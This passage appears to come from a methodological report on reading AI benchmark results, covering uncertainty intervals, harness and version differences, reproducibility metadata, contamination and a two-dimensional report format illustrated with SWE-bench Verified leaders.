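The checks in the previous sections need access to the model, the tasks or the results for each task. Most readers have only a published number. They can't rerun the test, but they can find out what the number refers to by asking, in this order:

1. Which version of the benchmark, which part of it and which metric does the score refer to?
2. Who ran the test, and who chose to publish the result?
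3. Which harness did they use, and how much reasoning effort did they allow the model?
4. How many times did they run it?
5. What kind of uncertainty does the interval cover, and at what level?
6. Which of these answers are missing?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an early answer can make the later questions irrelevant. For example, if two scores come from different versions of a benchmark, no number of runs will make them comparable.

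### Version, tester and harness

Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, runs models through a set of tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 61 points, five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By November, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was on a par with a model that scored 57. The most likely reason for the difference is a change in the index, which had reached version 5 by then.

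GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra. That score is probably on a different scale from Fable 5.1's 66 from September, so the two numbers may not show that OpenAI's new model still trailed an older Claude.

The second question matters because developers choose what to compare. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tested its new model against the other's. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI compared Astra mostly with its predecessor. Astra was ahead almost everywhere in OpenAI's charts, but Artificial Analysis, which ran both models itself, ranked Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices.

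An independent tester does not settle the third question, though. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded both, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, features the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. Both scores can be correct, but a reader who sees only the higher one will not know that it depends on the harness.

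### Runs and intervals on current leaderboards

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Its main charts show error bars of one standard error in each direction. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who wants a 95% interval has to roughly double them. Epoch also publishes its settings and, for most of these benchmarks, a log of every answer and how the software graded it.

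The log is useful because repeated runs can give a precise score that doesn't measure the ability being tested. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would score 25%. The model often failed to put its answer in the required form, and Epoch's software gives no points for such replies.

Artificial Analysis gives less information about uncertainty in its main ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the index, with their weights, settings and number of repeats. Four tests get a single run, three get three runs and two get five. The written announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra's second place includes no uncertainty interval.

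The published task counts allow a rough estimate:

standard error of the index = √(sum over tests of (weight × standard error of the test)²)

If a model scored 50% on every test, where the error from chance is largest, eight of the nine tests would contribute a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, most of it from four tests with 40 to 132 tasks each. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, is left out because it partly uses side-by-side comparisons and does not fit the simple formula. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a lead would have to be about 3 points to be significant, and GPT-6.2 Astra was only about 2 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The real threshold could be lower, because repeats reduce the noise, or higher, because AA-Briefcase adds some.

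On AA-3D, where people judge interactive 3D scenes that models have built, Artificial Analysis does show 95% intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives that model's range as 1,246 to 1,297, from 55 tasks. Epoch uses yet another level, 90%, for its own capabilities index. Readers therefore need to convert the intervals before comparing them:

| Interval shown | Standard errors either way | To get a 95% interval, multiply its width by |
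|---|---|---|
| One standard error (about 68%) | 1 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.19 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 1 |

OpenAI's launch page opens with plain percentages for GPT-6 Astra, such as 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Readers can't apply this conversion to a score published without an interval.

### What published results leave out

Every Eval Ever, one of two linked projects that try to make missing details visible, is a shared format and public database for test results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record describes who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. Contributors may leave fields blank, and if two records conflict, the database keeps both. It holds about 230,000 results.

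Evaluation Cards, published in June 2026, adds a layer for readers. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and the models. They trace each score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The cards then show four signals:

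| Signal | What it tells a reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings for a rerun: temperature and maximum output length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | Random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark someone has filled in | Whether the benchmark is any good |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Any check on how reporters describe their own role |
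| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | How much of the difference is chance |

Readers can choose a technical view or a plain one. The technical view lists missing fields, while the plain view might read, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards include no grades or pass mark. They also can't show that a score is credible, since a model may have trained on the answers to a fully documented test.

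Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for developers' records.

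These figures depend on what was entered in the database as well as on what evaluators disclosed. Artificial Analysis publishes its temperature and output limits on a separate methods page, and such details count as missing if nobody has copied them into the record. The 0.0% figure for developers suggests that the import may have missed some settings. IBM Research says that in the wider Every Eval Ever data, providers disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. Both figures are low, but the exact share depends on which records are counted and how.

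The completeness result needs even more caution. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies many of those fields, so the median benchmark probably had no imported description, even if its makers had documented it elsewhere.

Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Readers still can't tell from a single report whether another evaluator would get the same score.

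### What a disagreement between two reports proves

In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of those groups, or 51.9%. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower disagreement rate of 7.2%, calculated over all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. Many of those pairs probably had no metric in common, so 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable reports disagree. But it covers few results, and organisations may be more likely to retest popular models or surprising scores.

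The threshold is the same for every benchmark, so what it means depends on the number of tasks. Two evaluators who run the same model on the same tasks differ by chance only through prediction noise. For one run each:

standard error of the difference = √(2 × run-to-run variance / number of tasks)

If the run-to-run variance is 0.055, as it is for GPT-4.1 on the LeetCode problems, the difference between two runs on a 30-task test has a standard error of 6.1 points. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, chance alone would produce a larger difference about 40% of the time. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 points, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, it is 0.3 points, so even a 2-point difference would be strong evidence of different setups, although it would fall below the threshold.

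Anthropic reported a GPQA-Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%, plus or minus 3. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since both scores cover the same 198 questions. If the model had a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, which would make its score vary as much as possible between runs, a single run would typically differ from Epoch's average by about 3.6 points. The actual gap was nearly three times that. Epoch attributes it to different settings but can't identify which, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt and temperature.

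If two scores for the same named model differ by more than chance can explain, something else differed between the two runs. It may be the harness, the benchmark version, the grading or the company hosting the model. IBM Research describes a case in which researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found conflicting MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model and traced them to different harnesses. Such a difference does not prove that anyone cheated or that either score is wrong for its setup.

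Agreement between evaluators is also limited evidence, because two evaluators can get the same inflated score from the same contaminated tasks. But it shows that others can reproduce the score. When the Every Eval Ever team reran tests from HELM, an established academic leaderboard, most scores matched, and the team found faults in the procedure behind the mismatches.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

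No general rule requires evaluators to publish these details. The closest thing to an official standard in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three stages covered by the January 2026 draft: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March.

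In its draft guide, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to find out and to choose benchmarks that fit, so a report that follows the guide should let a reader compare the score with the claim. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but also expects it to help people who buy them. The guide is voluntary, so a buyer can ask for a report that follows it, but no rule requires the developer to provide one.

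The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, also relies on the AI 800-2 draft. It does not cover how to interpret results, and refers evaluators of agents to that draft and several other guides.

### The tie of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Six days later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

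The index is not an average of benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that one statistical model estimates every AI model's ability together with the difficulty and slope of every benchmark. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated ability more than the same score on an easy one. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability. Epoch scales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some of those results come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards to reduce that bias.

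In early September, before the tie, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If the intervals in November were about as wide, Fable 5.2's interval ran from roughly 171 to 177, and a gap of a point or two between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been well within the uncertainty.

Two models' separate intervals are a poor guide to the gap between their scores. In the September data, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, very close to the fixed point at 150, and its interval was about 1.1 points either way. The interval for Claude Fable 5 was almost three times as wide. Part of the uncertainty in the top scores therefore probably comes from how far to stretch the scale above 150, which would move all the leading models together. The gap between two of them could be more certain than their intervals suggest. Testing the gap would require an interval for the gap itself,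 and calling the models equal would require a margin chosen in advance.

Scores on this index also depend on when they were calculated. Epoch fits all the data at once, so a model's score can change even when nobody has tested it again. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but the November newsletter gave it 169. The leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that 3-point change equals about two and a half months of progress. Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points on the November scale, but a reader who used Astra's earlier score would have calculated a lead of 8.

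A tie on a general index can also hide differences between subjects. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 in software engineering. Other evaluators did not find the newer models tied. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, although they judged it bad at software engineering. These rankings don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different tasks and weight them differently.

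Hong tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The index compares models with one another, so even a record score on it does not show that a model can do a particular job.

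## Writing the two-dimensional report

A two-dimensional report gives a score and the evidence on its credibility side by side, without merging them into one figure. This saves readers from having to find out what the publisher left out, which is much of the work of judging a published score.

### What to report, and in what order

The report starts with the claim, because it determines which evidence matters. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) cites the test theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. Kane described the path from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

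"This system can resolve about 79% of problem reports like those in SWE-bench Verified" is specific enough to check, unlike "This model is good at programming." It is also about a system rather than a model. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* points out that a claim about the model alone would need results from several harnesses per model and several models per harness.

After the claim, the evaluator reports:

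1. the score and its interval, with the level and the kind of accuracy it covers
2. the rank interval, with its level, the number of entries and the date
3. the stability range, meaning the lowest and highest scores across prompts, harnesses and reruns
4. the audit findings, with the number of tasks reviewed and how the auditors chose them
5. the contamination findings, with the model and the method
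6. the checks that nobody made

### "Checked and sound" or "not checked"

A report should label each check as sound, faulty, inconclusive or not checked. Listing only the problems found makes "sound" and "not checked" look the same, which rewards evaluators who never look. The "inconclusive" label is needed for results such as the comparison of SWE-bench Verified tasks with matched tasks from outside the benchmark, which neither established contamination nor ruled it out.

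A report that calls a benchmark "sound" should include the number of tasks reviewers checked. If they find no broken tasks in a random sample of 30, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of broken tasks still reaches 11%. With a sample of 300, it reaches only 1.3%.

The evaluator should also name the check that was used. In *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a bug in their own evaluation software that recorded every failed script as a success. Automated tests and inspection of the output both missed the bug, so an entry describing the grading software as sound would have been honest but wrong.

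*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, already requires this kind of disclosure for automatic graders. The developer must state whether anyone compared the grader with human graders or another automatic one and, if so, how closely they agreed and whether the comparison covered all the questions or only some.

An unchecked item also distorts any single number meant to express credibility. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes multiplying the validity of three stages of an agent test: the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. In one example, the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, which leaves 42%. If nobody had measured the grading and the evaluator left it out, the product would be 56%, as if the grading were perfect. The problem is realistic, because Caban could not quantify the grading stage for any of the study's five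 benchmark setups. The formula is also only a heuristic that assumes the stages fail independently.

### A specimen: the leaders on SWE-bench Verified

On 27 February 2026, live-SWE and Sonar, both running Claude Opus 4.5, shared first place on SWE-bench Verified. The example below combines the leaderboard's results with the analysis in *SOTA or Luck?* and OpenAI's audit. "Not checked" means none of these sources includes the check.

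| Part of the report | Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Can resolve about 79% of problem reports like those in the benchmark | Each system |
| Score | 79.2%; 95% interval for similar tasks 75.4% to 82.5%, treating tasks as independent | Each system |
| Score adjusted for selection | 78.3% | The top two places on this leaderboard |
| Rank | 1 to 6 of 173 entries (80% interval) | Each system, among these entries |
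| Stability | Not checked | Each system |
| Task audit | Faulty: at least 82 of the 138 tasks reviewed. Not checked: the other 362 | The benchmark |
| Recall of the tasks | Found for some tasks; effect on the score unknown | Claude Opus 4.5, the model in both systems |
| Other gaps | Not checked: wrong solutions that passed, and answers looked up during the test | Each system and the benchmark |

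The 82 faulty tasks are a problem with the benchmark, so they belong in a report on any of the 173 entries, although some systems may have passed more of them than others. The recall finding concerns a particular model. OpenAI did not probe Doubao-Seed-Code, the model in the third-placed system, so a report on that system would have "not checked" in the recall row. If the row were missing, the third-placed system's score would look more credible than the first-placed system's only because OpenAI had not probed the model.

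The leaderboard scores can't fill in the stability row. A third system with Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, scored 76.8%, so the model's scores in these three harnesses range from 76.8% to 79.2%. That is not a stability range, because reasoning effort also differed, with Live-SWE running the model at medium and mini-SWE-agent at high. *SOTA or Luck?* also leaves variation between reruns to a separate assessment.

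Selection and recall tend to raise the score, while overly strict tests lower it, so the findings don't show whether 79.2% is too high or too low overall. A fair verdict would be that the two systems were among the leaders on this benchmark in February 2026, that the evidence doesn't show which was best, and that the score is weak evidence of how well they would do on code the model has never seen.

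Gilda and Gilda would add an expiry date, after which the evidence counts as "uncertain, not disproved". A suitable date is hard to choose in advance. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July, so an expiry date a year ahead would have been too late. It is more practical to date each check and repeat it after a relevant event, such as a new audit or a new benchmark version.

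### Plane, grade, flags or verdict

The specimen is a list of findings with a short verdict. The second dimension can take more compact forms, but they lose information.

The report can be drawn as **a plane**, with the score on one axis and a measure of credibility on the other. In *CreditAudit*, Song and colleagues plot 13 models by average score and by how much the score fluctuates between prompts, then divide the plane at the two medians. They call models with a high score and low fluctuation "safe defaults", and models with a low score and low fluctuation "predictable baselines". Readers can see both numbers and weigh them. But the credibility axis can show only one kind of doubt. A model that had memorised the whole test would score high and hardly fluctuate, so it would appear among the safe defaults.

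A letter grade also hides the size of the differences. Song and colleagues advise buyers with high-stakes uses to look for low fluctuation first, then compare scores within an acceptable grade. A buyer who insisted on AAA would choose Qwen3-32B (average 59.1, fluctuation 1.30) over GLM-4.5 (average 66.8, fluctuation 1.51), which gets only AA. Yet GLM-4.5 never scored below 64.3 under any of the ten prompts, while Qwen3-32B's average and fluctuation mean that none of its ten scores can be above 62.9. The buyer would have chosen the model that did worse under every prompt, a mistake that would be obvious if both models were plotted on the plane.

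Gilda and Gilda set a ceiling for each type of evidence: 0.70 for AI judges and crowd workers, 0.85 for automatic metrics, 0.95 for controlled human studies and 1.00 for mathematical proofs. They apply these ceilings to the scores themselves, so 97% on an automatically marked quiz becomes 85%. This merges the two dimensions again, so a reader can't distinguish a model that scored 97% from one that scored 86%.

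**A list of flags** keeps different doubts separate. Reuel and colleagues use this form in Evaluation Cards, where they attach each reproducibility warning to a particular model and metric rather than to the benchmark. But a list doesn't show how serious each doubt is. A missing temperature setting and a leaked answer key take up one line each, so the reader has to know which matters more.

**A written verdict** can weigh the findings, but it depends on the judgment of whoever writes it. Fixed rules reduce that problem. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* assigns each comparison of two systems the first of these labels that applies:

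- *unsupported*: the data do not cover the tasks that the claim is about
- *verifier-sensitive*: experts and an automatic grader pick different winners
- *underpowered*: the interval includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points
- *target-sensitive*: a different mix of tasks would change the conclusion or shift the gap substantially
- *stable*: none of these problems applies

Of the 45 pairs among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, 39 were underpowered, one was target-sensitive and five were stable. In simulations where the right label was known, the rules assigned it at least 95.7% of the time. But the verdicts depend on choices that a label doesn't show. With intervals wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pair was resolved. A label also shows only the first problem found on the list, so the procedure keeps all the flags too.

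A list of findings with a verdict at the top loses the least information. Adding a two-dimensional plot helps a buyer compare the stability of many models.

### The case for two dimensions

Two results can have the same score but differ in credibility. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' attempts graded by experts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' grades, while GPT-4o ranked first by grades from the model GPT-4o-mini. If two agents each scored 70%, one graded by experts and the other by GPT-4o-mini, readers could not tell from the percentages alone that the expert-graded score deserves more trust.

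Making a benchmark larger does not reduce doubts about its validity. Adding tasks made by the same method would narrow the interval around the score, so readers would trust the score more, even though it measured ability no better than before.

Keeping the findings separate also shows whether a benchmark needs more tasks, repairs or fresh tasks, which a single credibility figure would not.

### Could one wider interval carry everything?

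A statistician might object that the second dimension would be unnecessary if the published interval were wide enough to include every source of error. This is right for errors whose size an evaluator can estimate. The evaluator should adjust the score for selection and, as Messing does, include variation between prompts and judges in the interval.

Broken tasks are a partial exception, because an evaluator can at least set limits on their effect. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified passed 396 tasks, which could include none, some or all of the 82 faulty ones. Their score on the other 418 is therefore between 75.1% and 94.7%, before allowing for chance. The leaderboard publishes results for each task, so anyone with a list of the faulty tasks could calculate the exact score.

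Contamination is harder to include in the interval, because nobody knows how much it added to the score and readers reasonably disagree. Suppose one reader believes recall added at most 4 points to the leaders' score, and another believes it added at most 20. If each lowers the bottom of the interval by that amount, the first gets 71.4% to 82.5% and the second gets 55.4% to 82.5%. Publishing either interval would impose one reader's guess on everyone else, whereas reporting contamination as a separate finding lets readers apply their own. If a controlled experiment later measured the inflation, the evaluator could correct the score and include the remaining uncertainty in the interval.

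### Does credibility belong to a model?

Credibility belongs to a claim, so it makes no sense to call a model credible. This is a good reason not to attach a credit grade to a model's name, but it is not an objection to a report that starts from a claim.

The evidence in the specimen supports a claim about rankings on that leaderboard better than one about performance on a company's private code. It doesn't support claims about qualities that the tests never examined. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* gives the example of a grader that checks whether a script runs but not what state it leaves the system in. The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the checks for every claim, because only the verdict changes.

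### Gaming and cost

A published grade gives developers a new target. Song and colleagues plan to release *CreditAudit*'s prompts, so a developer could train a model on them and earn AAA without making the model steadier under other prompts. Gilda and Gilda say that some teams might rerun a benchmark only to renew its expiry date. They reply that a rerun does not move the evidence to a higher tier, but a team could still make old evidence look current.

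An outside evaluator can make gaming harder by writing new prompts after the model's release. Detailed findings are also harder to game than a grade, because readers can see how thorough each check was. Developers could still skip the checks they expect to fail, but a fixed list with skipped checks marked "not checked" would at least make the omissions visible.

Audits are expensive, which favours rich developers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro took another 1,430. But one audit serves everyone who uses the benchmark. The 828 reviews come to about five for each of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified.

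Checks on a particular model are a bigger problem, because each developer has to pay for its own reruns, reworded prompts and recall probes. A small developer's report will have more gaps, and buyers may prefer a rival's fuller one. Part of that disadvantage is justified, since buyers have less evidence about the small developer's model. Public bodies and independent evaluators could reduce the disadvantage by running the checks themselves. The paperwork need not cost much. Reuel and colleagues fill in Evaluation Cards automatically from existing records, because few evaluators adopted earlier forms that they had to complete by hand.

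### Do readers want only one number?

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that people often remember only the average and forget the confidence interval. It suggests plotting the individual results without the average, so that readers have no single number to remember. A leaderboard can hardly leave out the score, but it can print the interval and the main caveat on the same line.

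A single number also depends on how it is calculated. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models on the ten tests in HELM Lite, first by average score and then by lowest score, and no model made the top five in both rankings. The contrast is probably exaggerated. The leading models' lowest scores came from a translation test whose metric gives low values even to good translations, so the second ranking partly reflected translation ability.

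*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on what readers want. It reports interviews with eight computer scientists (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers). All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but used them as a rough guide. Seven wanted to see what each model costs, five wanted separate scores for different kinds of task, and some asked for confidence intervals. But one participant did not understand what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant, so extra numbers need an explanation.

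Sadeghi and colleagues recruited eight people through one university's computer science department and personal contacts. So small and narrow a sample can't represent readers in general, and they do not claim that it does. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, which fits poorly with the finding that all eight used them. Seven chose models mainly on other people's recommendations, so a better leaderboard might not change their decisions much. The study also did not test a two-dimensional report.

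Reuel and colleagues also interviewed policy specialists, who said that people in their field have little time for technical detail and need clear conclusions. The plain view of Evaluation Cards therefore includes a short summary of what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. A two-dimensional report could open with a similar summary and put the full table underneath.

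## Matching the decision to the evidence

A research team comparing this week's version of a model with last week's can use scores that are ten points too high if the error is the same both times, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release can't. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls the first use of a benchmark a compass, because it only has to show the direction of change correctly, and the second a certificate, because the score itself has to be accurate.

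The two uses also differ in who pays for a mistake. A team that misreads its compass usually wastes its own training run. If a system passes a test it should have failed, the cost usually falls on people who had no part in the testing. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing itself, but a regulator can seldom do that, and developers will optimise for whatever score the rules require. Each decision therefore depends on different parts of a report:

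| Decision | What has to be right | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding development | The direction of change | Scores from one unchanged setup, with intervals |
| Claiming a record | The order of the top systems | A paired test against the previous leader, and contamination findings |
| Choosing a model | The order on the buyer's own work | Stability, harness and results by type of task |
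| Judging a danger threshold | The level | The top of the interval, the strength of the harness, and an audit of failed tasks |

### When the order survives a new test

People who defend leaderboards often concede that the scores are inflated but say that the order is still right. The classic evidence comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process that had produced the ImageNet benchmark and collected 10,000 new images. Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The new scores followed the old ones closely:

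new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so the better models lost slightly less. If years of tuning on the old images had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Even so, the model in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first. Their old scores were 82.9% and 82.5%, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

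Language models show a similar pattern. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the results of 47 public models on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. The rank correlation between the original questions and paraphrased versions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy but largely preserved the order of the models.

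Xiao and Cheng's data cover models from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. Their method also can't detect inflation that all the models share, so for these public models the evidence for the first half of the title comes from earlier research.

### When it does not

The defence is weakest for models with nearly equal scores, which are the ones people argue about. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored hundreds of models on five benchmarks, using only the half of the questions on which success depended least on a model's family (such as Qwen or Llama), after allowing for ability. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. But among pairs within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when a random half of the questions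 was used. On the fifth benchmark, about a third of the close pairs changed order with either kind of half. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that the order of first and second place is reliable, because most pairs in a large pool are far apart.

Unequal preparation also changes the order of models. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, one of them fell 17 places once paraphrased questions replaced the originals. Preparation can also differ without contamination, because one developer may have trained more on that type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model some practice on each test before scoring it. The rankings on two mathematics tests then agreed much better than before.

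A new test may also measure something slightly different. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared rankings of 29 models on tests written in a local language with their rankings on translated versions of MMLU. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement reached 0.89 but was only 0.51 where the local test required knowledge specific to Sweden. The paper warns that even high agreement may only show that strong models do well on most tests. Rewording can also affect rankings more on some tests than others. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words left the order on MMLU stable but moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th to 12th on SQuAD, a reading test.

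Rankings of models as agents can also depend on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. Its estimates for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a general ranking of models as agents, the paper recommends spreading the tasks over several benchmarks. Using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

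### Claiming a record

In 2025, between 20% and 41% of the papers accepted at each of six major AI conferences used the phrase "state of the art" in their abstracts. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take this to mean more than the highest average. He proposes three checks on the leader's results across a benchmark's datasets, which may be separate tests or parts of one, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU:

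effect size = average lead / standard deviation of the leads across datasets

share won = share of datasets on which the leader scores higher

breakdown point = smallest share of datasets whose removal ends the lead

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is 0.2 or less, the share won is 60% or less, or the breakdown point is 20% or less.

Suppose Model A beats Model B by 12 points on one dataset and by 1 point on four others, and loses by 1 point on the remaining five. Its average lead is 1.1 points and the standard deviation is about 4.0, so the effect size of 0.28 passes. But Model A wins on only half the datasets, and removing the one with the 12-point lead puts Model B ahead, so it fails the other two checks.

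Oh applied the checks to every pair among the top 20 models on eight leaderboards and the top 14 on two more. Of the 1,702 pairs, about 52% failed at least one check. The rate was lower on the two language-model leaderboards, at 39% for MMLU and 44% for LiveBench, and highest in time-series forecasting, at 75%. For pairs among the top ten MMLU models, the rate was 53%. The ten leaderboards are not fully separate, since three are parts of one benchmark for tabular data and two score the same forecasts in different ways.

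The "more than half" figure depends on the thresholds. If a bare majority of datasets is enough for the second check, the pooled rate falls to 49%. Oh writes that rates stay above 50% even at the most lenient setting of any one threshold, but his table has five leaderboards below 50%.

The three checks are also less independent than Oh says. If a model's leads follow a bell curve, the effect size alone determines both the share of datasets it wins and the breakdown point. Winning 60% of the datasets then requires an effect size of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% requires 0.35. The breakdown check is therefore the strictest, and it had the highest failure rate on eight of the ten leaderboards.

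The checks also don't replace a significance test. On the speech recognition leaderboard, which has only eight datasets, 54% of pairs passed all three checks but 9% differed significantly. On MMLU, 61% passed and 75% differed significantly. The "effect size" also doesn't measure practical importance. A model that leads by about 0.1 points on every dataset easily passes all three checks, although few users would notice the difference.

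If a result fails one of the three checks, it is fair to question the wording of the claim, and Oh asks for no more than that. It would be unfair to reject the model for that failure, because the average can be what the reader wants, and a diverse benchmark should have different winners on different parts. The claim "ranks first on this benchmark's average" needs none of the three checks. "Better on most tasks" needs the share won, and "better whichever datasets are included" needs the breakdown point. A claim to have beaten the previous record also needs the paired test and the adjustment for selection.

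### Choosing a model for a pipeline or for single questions

In *CreditAudit*, Song and colleagues recommend judging models by stability first and score second for agents and for work where failures have serious consequences. They give the score more weight for one-off questions with a fixed prompt. Their reason is that an agent makes many decisions in a row, so one badly formatted reply or wrong choice of tool can ruin the whole job.

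Some arithmetic shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently. A steady model that passes 98% of steps under any prompt completes 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of jobs. A second model passes 99% of steps under nine styles of prompt but only 80% under a tenth:

| Prompts in the pipeline | Jobs the second model completes |
|---|---|
| One of the nine good styles throughout | 82% |
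| All ten styles, two steps each | 53% |
| The bad style throughout | 1% |

The second model is the better choice if the company controls the prompts and has tested them, but a poor one if a routine update could introduce the bad style. In the middle row, most of the loss comes from the lower average of 97.1%. A perfectly steady model with that average would complete 56% of jobs, only slightly more than 53%. For a long pipeline, the lowest score under any prompt it might use therefore matters more than the standard deviation.

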